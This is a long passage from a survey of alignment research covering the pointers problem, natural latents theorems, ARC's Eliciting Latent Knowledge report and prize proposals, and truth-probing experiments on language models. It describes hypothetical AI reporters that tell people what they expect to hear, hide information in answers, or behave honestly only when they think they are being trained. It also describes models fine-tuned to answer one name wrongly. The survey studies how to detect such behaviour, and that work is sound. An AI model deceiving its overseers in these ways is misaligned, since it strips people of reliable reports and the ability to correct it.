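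He suggests starting from the person's beliefs about the AI. A patient might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression to judge how depressed they are better than they can themselves, and a person could come to trust an AI's estimates in the same way. The AI should then use models that the person would consider good at tracking what they care about. Its estimates should correlate with the true value, as the person understands it. If the AI instead aimed to match the person's own estimate, it could succeed by fooling them. This defines the AI's aim in terms the person can understand, but people would still need a way to tell whether their trust in it was justified.

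Demski also responds to several readers who were puzzled that the happiness of nonexistent ghosts should be a problem at all. He imagines a society whose members justify honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. An AI can handle this if it can predict how a believer's values would change on learning the truth. The hard case is a believer who would not trust that change. They might keep all their old values without the explanation, keep only those that never depended on ghosts, such as enjoying beauty and dancing, or work out case by case which values the belief had distorted. One reader replied that most people's motives don't involve ghosts and would keep guiding them, much as Dai had said of religious believers. That makes the hard case rare for ghosts, but it is less reassuring if most everyday concepts are like depression.

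In the comments on Wentworth's post, Demski had argued that nobody should impose a method of translation from outside, because how to handle a mismatch depends on the person's own preferences. He wanted the AI to learn a person's prior as well as their utility function. If the AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't, the person has no reason to trust its plans, however well it understands their values. If the person does trust the AI's model, an AI that reasons from the person's beliefs will trust it too, so this approach loses nothing. An earlier version of the idea had met strong resistance because human beliefs are often irrational, so Demski now specified that the AI should use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection.

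Unlike Demski, Wentworth thought there probably was a general way to find correspondences, as long as it could report an error in cases like ghosts instead of returning a wrong answer. He agreed with him that deciding what to do after an error would take philosophical work of the kind Demski described. Their views therefore differ most over cases like depression, where a method might find a reasonable match that the person would reject.

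### Is it enough for the AI to have the concept?

A commenter doubted that the problem would persist in a highly capable AI, which would surely understand what people mean by ordinary English words. Wentworth replied that the AI must also do what they mean. Suppose people train an AI to maximise how often a user presses a button, and the user promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the user has in mind and still supply a design with harmful side effects that the user won't notice until after pressing the button.

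The commenter thought this was a different problem. Wentworth had defined the pointers problem as finding the variables in one model that correspond to those in another, and the commenter thought English sentences could do that. Getting the AI to care about those variables was a matter of motivation, unrelated to ghosts. The commenter illustrated this with four imaginary aliens. One obeys any command it understands, so an English phrase is enough to direct it. Another needs rewards for good behaviour, a third needs surgery on particular neurons, and a fourth would change only after millennia of selective breeding. If a "pointer" had to be enough to make each of them act, the commenter argued, it would be a complete plan for alignment.

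Wentworth answered that each case involves the same task of specifying the right thing and nothing else. The phrase has to cover whatever the first alien wouldn't guess, the rewards must not favour some other behaviour, and the surgeon has to identify the right neurons. For him, whether a matching concept exists was only one part of the pointers problem. An AI can have a concept without anybody knowing which of its internal variables represents it.

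Others doubted that the concepts would even match. An AI's idea of a fusion generator might leave out the safety features that a person takes for granted. After GPT-4's release, a commenter argued that this worry was out of date. A robot running a language model passes the nearest butter when asked to "pass the butter", even though nobody can explain mathematically what "butter" refers to in its network.

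Such systems are good evidence that an AI can learn everyday human concepts, which weakens the case for expecting wholly alien ontologies. They are less relevant to Wentworth's reply, because an AI can understand a request without adopting it as a goal. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), a later post in Wentworth's research programme, an AI has to connect its own goals to the structure that represents a human concept, not just keep track of "quoted human concepts".

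### When two models must share a variable

Wentworth's original post had suggested a possible route to a solution. An alien with a very different world model could still notice that trees resemble one another, and so learn about the rest by examining one. Learning that pattern helps with prediction, whatever other concepts the learner has. This idea became the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a short summary, Wentworth describes an abstraction as the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones.

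Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when two minds must share a given concept. They note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that a child has mostly worked out what the words could refer to before hearing them. They also cite similarities between separately trained neural networks. Neither observation guarantees that a given concept will be shared, so they looked for conditions that would.

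They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so that $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough to determine $\Lambda$, so that $H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$.

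Here $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after learning $X_1$. An unseen fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Two well-separated regions of the gas have the same temperature, so it can be measured in either one. Once the temperature is known, the arrangement of molecules in one region gives almost no information about the arrangement in the other.

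The first theorem is that any variable that meets the mediation condition determines any variable that meets the redundancy condition. Let $\Lambda$ be the mediator and $\Lambda'$ the redundant variable. Since each part determines $\Lambda'$, there are functions with $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But these are always equal, and two variables can be both equal and independent only if they are constant. So once $\Lambda$ is known, $\Lambda'$ has only one possible value. The theorem also holds approximately. If the mediation condition fails by at most $\epsilon_{med}$ bits and the redundancy condition by at most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits, then

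$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}.$$

The second theorem applies this to translation. Suppose Alice's latent variable and Bob's are both mediators. Alice can be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" follows from the first theorem. The "only if" holds because Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable. It is a mediator, since once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ gives no further information about it. For Alice to be certain, her variable must therefore be a function of $X_1$, and by the same argument a function of $X_2$. If both agents' variables are natural, each determines the other.

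This improves on de Blanc's approach in one respect. For the lamp in the sealed room, his method could return the reversed goal as easily as the right one. The theorem instead gives no guarantee, which is close to the error message Wentworth had wanted. It gives none because the readings from outside the room do not determine whether the lamp is on, so "on" is not a natural latent over those readings.

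### A coin of two types

Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Alice and Bob watch somebody flip one coin five times, and then another five times. Alice's model has a latent variable for the type of coin, and she wants the type to be heads-favouring. Bob's model is a tangled neural network that makes the same predictions.

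Alice's variable meets the mediation condition exactly, because the two batches are independent once the type is known. It nearly meets the redundancy condition. About 8 per cent of the time, a batch splits three to two, which leaves odds of 9 to 1 on the type; otherwise the odds are at least 729 to 1. On average, one batch leaves about 0.043 bits of uncertainty about the type. Any variable in Bob's network that fully explains the connection between the batches must therefore determine the type to within 0.086 bits. Bob's model thus contains the information needed for Alice's goal, though it may have no variable called "type".

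Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. They ask whether heads or tails is in the majority. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The bias is an exact mediator, so knowing it must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

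The exact bias fits the definition of a natural latent less well than the type of coin does. A thousand flips of a nearly fair coin determine its bias only to within about 0.03, so neither batch fully determines it. Researchers in this programme call a latent variable "stochastic" if it meets a weaker redundancy condition, which is that once one part of the world is known, the other part adds no information about the variable. A reader gave the example of a room's temperature, which affects whether a mirror fogs and whether someone has goose pimples. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but each may reveal whether it is above or below some level. That coarser fact is "deterministic", as the 2025 theorems require.

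How widely the theorems apply depends partly on whether every stochastic natural latent comes with a deterministic one. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) announced a proof that it does. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), report that they set out to improve the proof and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. In August 2026, after a month of work with language models, Lorell produced a new proof and checked it in Lean, a proof-checking language. It shows that for every stochastic natural latent there is a deterministic one with at most 1,771 times the total error. That factor is too large to be much use in practice, since an error of a thousandth of a bit could become almost 2 bits. Readers soon cut it to below 7, also in Lean, and showed that it must be more than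 2.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about the two parts of the world, but in the pointers problem the AI's model is supposed to be better than the person's. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that even a small disagreement can lead to very different natural latents. In its example, a channel carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2<sup>50</sup>, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind. Yet Alice's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message, and Bob's contains nothing.

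Readers disagreed about how much this matters. One thought small updates should be able to transform a model, since a short scientific paper can overturn a theory. Another said people need to be able to pin down which concept they are referring to, and that the example undermined this. A third answered that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds, and that a person and an AI trained on human data probably don't differ in this way. The post offers a partial fix, a way of constructing natural latents that makes them change less when the predictions change, although the guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows. At the time of the 2025 paper, there was still no general version of the theorems for agents who only roughly agree. Translation is therefore most secure where the AI predicts no better than people do, which is where people would least need its help.

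The redundancy condition also excludes some of Wentworth's original examples. A natural latent has to be recoverable from either part of the world alone. If the two parts are two sets of pictures, a genocide that neither set shows cannot be a natural latent over them. It might still be a natural latent over other evidence, such as graves in one district and missing people in another, if the person and the AI agree about what to expect there. A stranger's private feelings are less likely to leave two independent traces. One reader of the 2025 paper identified this as the remaining challenge, because people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* warned that the approach could bring back the problems of deception and wireheading unless its users were careful.

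Even a successful translation may not preserve what the person valued. Suppose somebody attributes creaking stairs and cold draughts in an old house to a ghost, and their model meets both conditions. An AI makes the same predictions but attributes these events to the wind. According to the theorem, the AI can use its wind variable to determine exactly when the person would say the ghost is present. But it still has no way to make the ghost happy, and the person is unlikely to accept the wind as a substitute. The theorem guarantees that the information carries over, but Demski wanted to let the person decide whether the value should too.

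Most everyday concepts are also more complicated than the bias of a coin. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that concepts such as cars, trees and rolling will be structures built from several natural latents, each with its own conditions, and calls natural latents a "foundational tool" for describing them. In *Condensation* (2025), Demski introduces a theory by Sam Eisenstat that has similar aims and also tries to explain how minds should choose their latent variables.

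Researchers also have to find the right variable in a particular AI. If they discover a pattern of activity in a neural network that mediates between two sets of die rolls, they know that it encodes the die's bias, but it may encode much more. If they can also recover the pattern from either set of rolls, it must carry approximately the same information as the bias. They can use these conditions to test a candidate pattern, but they still have to find one. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate must do the hard work of learning which words refer to which natural latents. When a reader asked about applications to AI safety, one of the two replied that anyone trying to apply the results directly to large language models was probably "very deeply confused", and that the theory of agents had to come first.

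## Eliciting latent knowledge and the translation between AI and human concepts

The theorems about natural latents give conditions under which an AI's model must contain the information behind a human concept, but people still have to find that information. Four years before Wentworth and Lorell's paper, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggested training the AI to report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get honest answers from an AI about facts that its predictions depend on but that people can't see. They called this problem ELK, after the report's title. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

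### The vault and the camera

The report's example is a vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. A neural network called the predictor receives the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos people would rate highly. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted video.

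The highest-rated actions may feed the camera a false picture or let a robber swap the diamond for a fake. This resembles Wentworth's example of the genocide that the pictures don't show. However, if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because somebody has tampered with it, its calculations must represent the tampering somewhere.

ARC proposes attaching a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. More cameras would also help, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would still work if the AI could defeat every sensor.

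*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives no formal definition of what it means for the predictor to "know" something, but it lists signs of such knowledge. One sign is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks a fact about the world and improves its predictions.

### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the predictor and the people both use Bayes nets, networks of variables much like Wentworth's causal graphs. The predictor's net might record what is at every point in space. The people's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

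A direct translator is a reporter that works out the people's variables from the predictor's. Here, it would search the points until it found the diamond, then report which of the people's categories that point belongs to. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

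| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer people give in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber clumsily tapes a photo over the lens and takes the diamond | A crooked photo | No | No | No |
| A robber replaces the camera feed without trace and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes | None, if they realise they can't tell |

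People can give reliable answers only in the first three cases, and both reporters get those right. Training therefore rewards them equally, although they disagree about the undetectable theft, the case that people need a reporter for. If somebody mistakenly labels that case "yes", training will favour the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake.

Christiano and colleagues mostly leave such mistakes aside. They argue that if a reporter needs only 10,000 training examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough, and careful labelling might achieve that. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would score equally well in training.

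### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC treats the research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. The situation must be possible but can be unlikely, because ARC fears that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to replace it.

One proposal is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the observers. A trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer in training. But a reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks all hundred flaws. It would match the operator's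 labels and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody has discovered, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

The builder then suggests using AI assistants to help people discover that physics. The breaker answers that training a neural network may be a much cheaper way to acquire such knowledge than anything resembling science. For example, training a system to explain why each protein folds as it does may cost far more than training one only to predict the folds. ARC wants a method that adds little to the cost of training the original AI, so that developers have no strong incentive to skip it. Within that budget, the predictor may still contain knowledge that even the best-informed people lack, and a reporter that simulates those people will leave it out.

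People could also try to adopt the best-predicting model directly. In a technique called imitative generalization, a program searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and people then reason with the result. This might give them the predictor's knowledge, but the best model may contain no variables for "diamond" or "robber". In that case, people could use it to predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room.

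The builder now faces the same obstacle as the designers of MIRI's diamond-making agent. Christiano and colleagues adopt MIRI's term for it, "ontology identification". They compare it to aliens sending us the code of a simulation that contains our world. We might eventually find ourselves in the code, and the right match might be obvious once we found it. ARC wanted to know what would make the match obvious, so that a training method could look for the same thing.

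Christiano and colleagues thought ontology identification was only part of ELK. A predictor might also contain processes that make plans or train further models, each with its own knowledge. They were unsure whether ontology identification was 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or 5 per cent.

### How the translator can be more complex than the simulator

Training methods can favour simple programs, and the direct translator looks simpler than the human simulator because it needs only a kind of dictionary, while the simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world. However, the dictionary may have to grow with the AI's model, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the person's.

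Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, the grid of live and dead cells that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2001. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain these totals with a few kinds of object. One kind always has five live cells and moves diagonally, so if one is at position (4, 10) at step 30, people expect it at (5, 11) at step 34.

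A human simulator needs the people's rules for how such objects behave, while a direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, to look for in the grid. As the objects get larger, the rules get only a little longer, but the patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells.

Suppose the rules take 5,000 bits to write down, and there are five kinds of object whose patterns take one bit per cell. If each pattern covers 100 cells, the translator's dictionary takes 500 bits, so a penalty on complexity favours the translator. If each covers 10,000 cells, the dictionary takes 50,000 bits, so the penalty favours the simulator.

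ARC expects the mismatch between how people and real AI systems represent the world to be less tidy than the one between cells and objects, or between atoms and diamonds. It worries most about "messy" mismatches, in which an AI makes good predictions using internal structures that people wouldn't recognise as concepts. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that large language models already worked partly this way, and equally possible that they mostly used human concepts that nobody had located yet.

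### Other ways to penalise the simulator

A penalty on computing time might work better than one on complexity. The human simulator has to infer what a human would believe from the video every time it answers, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10<sup>13</sup> variables and an answer depends on a fixed share of them, the lookup is slow too, whereas the time needed for human-style reasoning doesn't grow with the predictor. Some reasoning, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, is practically impossible, but the translator probably couldn't answer a question that hard either. ARC left open whether somebody could find questions that are slow only for the simulator.

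Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor has to calculate that a robber takes the diamond before it can calculate what the camera shows afterwards. A translator can answer from the earlier stage, but a simulator needs the later one because its answer depends on whether the video reveals the theft. Training could therefore penalise reporters for relying on late stages.

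The counterexample is a careful robber who rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is still uncertain. A reporter can therefore answer sooner than an honest one if it says "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that people will think it is.

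Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains the idea with a Chinese translator whom you suspect of making things up. If you play a recording in Japanese or Klingon, an honest translator won't be able to translate it, but a fake one will still produce a translation. In the same way, a direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, while a human simulator needs only a predicted video. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it was attached to the predictor it was trained with and outputting nonsense if it wasn't. The check would require a description of that predictor, which could be short if the predictor was a huge simulation governed by a few simple laws.

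The last main proposal is to look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose some feature of an action sequence, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, helps to corrupt the camera. When that feature is present, the predictor assigns a 49 per cent chance to tampering and a 1 per cent chance to the vault really stopping the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't know what the feature does, and they give each event a 1 per cent chance.

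A direct translator reports the predictor's own figures and treats tampering and a successful defence as independent events. A human simulator relies on the video, in which the diamond looks safe in about half of cases. Since people consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, it reports each in about 25 per cent of cases. It almost never reports both, because either one would explain the video, whereas independent events with those probabilities would occur together about 6 per cent of the time. A person could notice this pattern without knowing which individual answers were false.

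In response, the breaker describes a reporter that adjusts its answers to hide the pattern, using an amount of computation that doesn't grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give the direct translator a real advantage.

### What ELK took from the older problem

Like the older problem, ELK involves finding a familiar thing in an unfamiliar model, but it does not address how an AI's own goal survives a change of model. Unlike de Blanc's agent, ARC's predictor has no utility function that an ontology shift could break. The goal of protecting the diamond belongs to people, and the reporter gives them the facts they need to pursue it.

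Christiano and colleagues describe this as mostly a difference of framing, but a reporter is useful only while it can interpret its predictor. They mention that designers may need to keep retraining the predictor on more sophisticated plans, but they don't discuss the complications. One would be an ontology shift that makes the reporter's translation of the predictor's concepts out of date.

They also explain why de Blanc's rule for matching two models would fail. Suppose somebody has stolen the diamond and rigged the camera so that everything looks normal. The rule matches this situation to the state in the people's model that best reproduces the sensor readings and what follows from them. That state is "the diamond is safe", which accounts for everything the camera will show. "The camera has been rigged" fits less well if people think a fake might be discovered. In the example of the lamp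 in the sealed room, the right and wrong matches fit equally well, but here the wrong one fits better.

### Only straightforward questions

ARC further narrowed the problem by asking only for answers to questions that its *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls "straightforward", meaning that they have an unambiguous answer that the AI knows. The diamond is clearly gone if a thief swaps it for a fake, but it is less clear whether the same diamond is still there if someone replaces its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years. ARC would not reject a training method for giving an odd answer in the second case.

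This excludes Yudkowsky's question of whether a chimpanzee is a person and many of Armstrong's splintered concepts. Christiano and colleagues call model splintering "in some sense the 'other half' of ontology identification", because splintering starts with a translation that already works in clear cases.

ARC illustrates the boundary with people who believe that miasma causes flu. An AI that knows about viruses has no variable for miasma. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, ARC would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real is causing the pattern that people use the word to describe. If someone poisoned the guests, the reporter should say that it was not. But the people's idea of miasma is too vague to support many definite answers, so ARC would not use this case to reject a proposal either.

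Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that straightforward questions are enough. If an AI keeps people safe and gives them room to learn, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. A person could use the reporter's answers to choose which possible version of themselves tomorrow they would most trust to make the next decision, and that version could choose a successor in the same way. If it ever became unclear whether people were alive and healthy, something would already have gone wrong.

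ARC acknowledged that this would not catch subtle manipulation. Somebody might watch a ten-second advertisement carefully designed to influence them, and decide five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. No straightforward question would reveal what had happened. ARC tentatively suggested comparing this future with those in which the person watched other, equally harmless-looking advertisements. In almost all of them, the person doesn't care about paperclips, so the AI should give little weight to the future in which they do. This would require reliable answers about what would have happened in other circumstances, and ARC wasn't sure that a solution to ELK would provide them.

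### The prize contest

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training methods that survived every counterexample it had already listed. A proposal could still win if ARC defeated it with a new counterexample. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round drew 30 proposals, and ARC awarded $70,000 to 8 people. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports a final total of 197 proposals and $274,000 awarded, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

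The results describe the main families of proposals, which cover about 90 per cent of the submissions, and give counterexamples to them. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

In the most popular prize-winning approach, a second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and training rewards the reporter for being useful. Honest answers would help with the task, but the reporter could also help by encoding information in its choice of words. If designers prevented that, it could hide the information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

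Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. For example, a robber might hide the theft by raising a screen with a false picture in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until it goes up between two video frames and nobody can see it happen. The world has barely changed since the previous attempt, so a direct translator still reports that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator suddenly switches to reporting that it is safe.

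Training could penalise such jumps, but only if similar situations have similar representations inside the predictor. A predictor might instead store its beliefs as sentences, in which case adding "not" would barely change the representation but greatly change the situation it describes. An honest reporter would then have to make such jumps too.

Several entrants proposed training a series of reporters, the approach closest to the older problem of ontology shifts. They would start with a predictor so simple that the direct translator was also the simplest reporter. As the predictor improved in small steps, they would make the smallest change to the reporter that kept it accurate, hoping it would stay honest.

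ARC's counterexample is an ontology shift. A predictor that has been tracking single cells in the Game of Life might begin to track whole moving objects as well. Even if the new method has little influence on its predictions at first, an honest reporter needs a new way to translate it, whereas adding a human simulator to the reporter might take a smaller change. A reporter with that simulator added would translate honestly when the predictor used its old ontology, but tell people what they expected to hear when the predictor used the new one.

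### Would a solution prove too much?

One response to ARC's report argued that a method that reliably solves ontology identification from limited data might be too powerful to exist. It considered a method that takes a predictor and a set of cases that people have labelled correctly, and produces a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed never to output "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to output "yes" in at least one case outside the labelled set.

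People could apply such a method repeatedly to its own results. Suppose the diamond is safe under 400 of 1,000 possible plans, and people can recognise 50 of the 400. The reporter finds at least one more and can't be wrong about it. People add that plan to the labelled set and train a new reporter, which finds another. After at most 350 rounds, they have found all 400.

The response then considers questions that depend on what people value. The finished reporter would have to answer these correctly in every case, including cases where people had never decided how to extend the concept. The original labels covered only simple, objective questions, so it is hard to see where the reporter would have gotten its information about people's values. The response treats this as implausible, but it identifies no contradiction and does not claim to have proved that ontology identification is impossible.

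Critics replied that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could classify a case as ambiguous, and a planner could then choose a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe. Another critic pointed out that the argument works only if the method can make progress from every possible labelled set. If the cases include ambiguous ones, that assumption is implausible, so its implausible consequences are unsurprising. ARC had excluded ambiguous cases from the start.

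The authors answered that knowing where to stop can also depend on values. They imagine an operation that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs work perfectly, but it will starve because its body can't digest any food on Earth. If somebody asks only whether the dog is healthy, the reporter should not answer. But a mirror-image diamond is as good as the original, and so is a dog that someone has merely turned around. The authors argued that the reporter needs information about what people value in dogs and diamonds to tell a harmless change from a fatal one.

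The dog example shows how a straightforward question can stop being straightforward without anybody noticing. It doesn't make the general argument sound, though, because a method could find many new cases and then stop. The paper objects that without some guarantee of progress, a method could simply memorise its labels. But ARC needs a reporter that does well from the labels people can actually provide, which is a much weaker requirement than progress from every possible starting point. A reporter that recognised another 200 safe plans and marked the rest as uncertain would be very useful, and nobody would have to explain how it had learned human values.

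### ARC's later work

ARC has since moved away from most of the approaches in its 2021 report. Christiano and colleagues were then most excited about the vaguest one, which was to examine the reasons a reporter's answers fit together as people expect. A direct translator's answers fit because it exposes structure that the predictor already contains, while a human simulator's fit because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. They had no exact definition of such a reason. ARC's later paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* addresses an open problem that ARC described as central to its approach to ELK at the time.

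Knowing why the predictor forecasts a picture could help people judge plans for the vault even without a complete translation between its concepts and theirs. People expect a diamond that is on camera now to be there a minute later because diamonds normally stay where they are. If the predictor forecasts the same picture for some other reason, people can reject the plan. The 2021 report had already said that ELK's key requirement was to distinguish the expected history behind a picture from alternative histories.

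A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 became sceptical that this could work. Some regularities in a network's behaviour have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words occur together in its training data. A method that treats this as a brute fact might also treat "the model behaves well" as one, without checking whether it does so only to deceive people.

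Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. ARC would take facts as given only if they concern the outside data, and prefer simple ones. The pairing of "Barack" and "Obama" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. He added that separating facts about data from facts about computation still needed work and was not ARC's main focus.

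In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who had come back as executive director, describes a plan that no longer centres on a reporter. ARC would find mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour in training, use them to predict its behaviour in new situations, and use those predictions to improve the training. One of his examples is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. Like the human simulator, it would answer correctly in training and fail when people could no longer check its answers.

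The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

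## Tests of whether human concepts can be found inside neural networks

ARC's builder and breaker argued about hypothetical predictors. From 2022, researchers studied similar questions in language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Each layer of such a network produces an activation, a list of thousands of numbers. A probe is a small model trained to read one fact from an activation, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

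If a probe works, the network contains the fact in a form that is easy to extract. That can happen in a network that has the usual human concepts but gives wrong answers. De Blanc's agent and MIRI's diamond-maker posed a harder problem, because their world models might contain nothing that corresponds to the human concept. Most of the early experiments tested whether networks reported honestly using concepts they shared with humans, and only a few involved a network whose concepts differed from human ones.

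### Looking for truth without labels

In 2022 Collin Burns and three colleagues trained a probe without telling it any right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and records the network's activation for both. The probe gives the statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

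The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second penalises a probe that gives both statements a probability of 0.5, which scores 0.25, compared with 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

On average, the probes answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. They also remained accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers to earlier questions, which lowered one model's own accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. The method was attractive for ELK because it used no human labels and so had no human mistakes to copy.

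However, swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the score unchanged, so the method divides statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. De Blanc's rule left the same ambiguity about the lamp in the sealed room. Burns and colleagues evaluated their probes using whichever labelling was more accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that the ambiguity extends to any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana. A probe that gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent, gets a perfect score of zero. When they added one of two random words to each question, the probes often detected which word had been added. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often predicted her opinion instead of the right answer. A probe that outputs what somebody in the text thinks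 closely resembles ARC's human simulator.

The same year, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements often failed on negated versions of them. Apparently, a probe could easily detect some other property that correlated with truth in the training examples. None of these experiments involved a difference of ontology, since every question was about ordinary matters such as the sentiment of a film review.

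### Models that answer Bob wrongly

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, started its own ELK project by building on contrast-consistent search. In 2023 its researchers created a more direct test. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". The 12 datasets included addition problems and questions of fact.

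The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random true statement above a random false one. The best method used labelled examples and recovered 89 per cent of the gap in this score between the models' truthful and untruthful answers. If the models' own score fell from 1.0 for Alice to 0.2 for Bob, the probe would score about 0.91 on Bob's questions. The method recovered 75 per cent of the gap when the test questions were harder than any in the probe's training data.

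This is encouraging evidence about ELK's easier half. A network can output a falsehood while its middle layers still contain the truth, and a probe trained where people know the answers can carry over to cases where the output is wrong. But the models had learned to add before they were trained to mislead Bob, so the correct sum was probably left over from earlier training. A person could also check both the right and the wrong sums, so the experiment did not include a fact that people had no concept for.

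### Weak teachers and strong students

OpenAI approached the problem through training instead of probes. In 2023 Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors and a large one as a stand-in for a superhuman AI. They trained the small model on correct labels, let it label new examples with its own mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. The measure of success was

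$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}},$$

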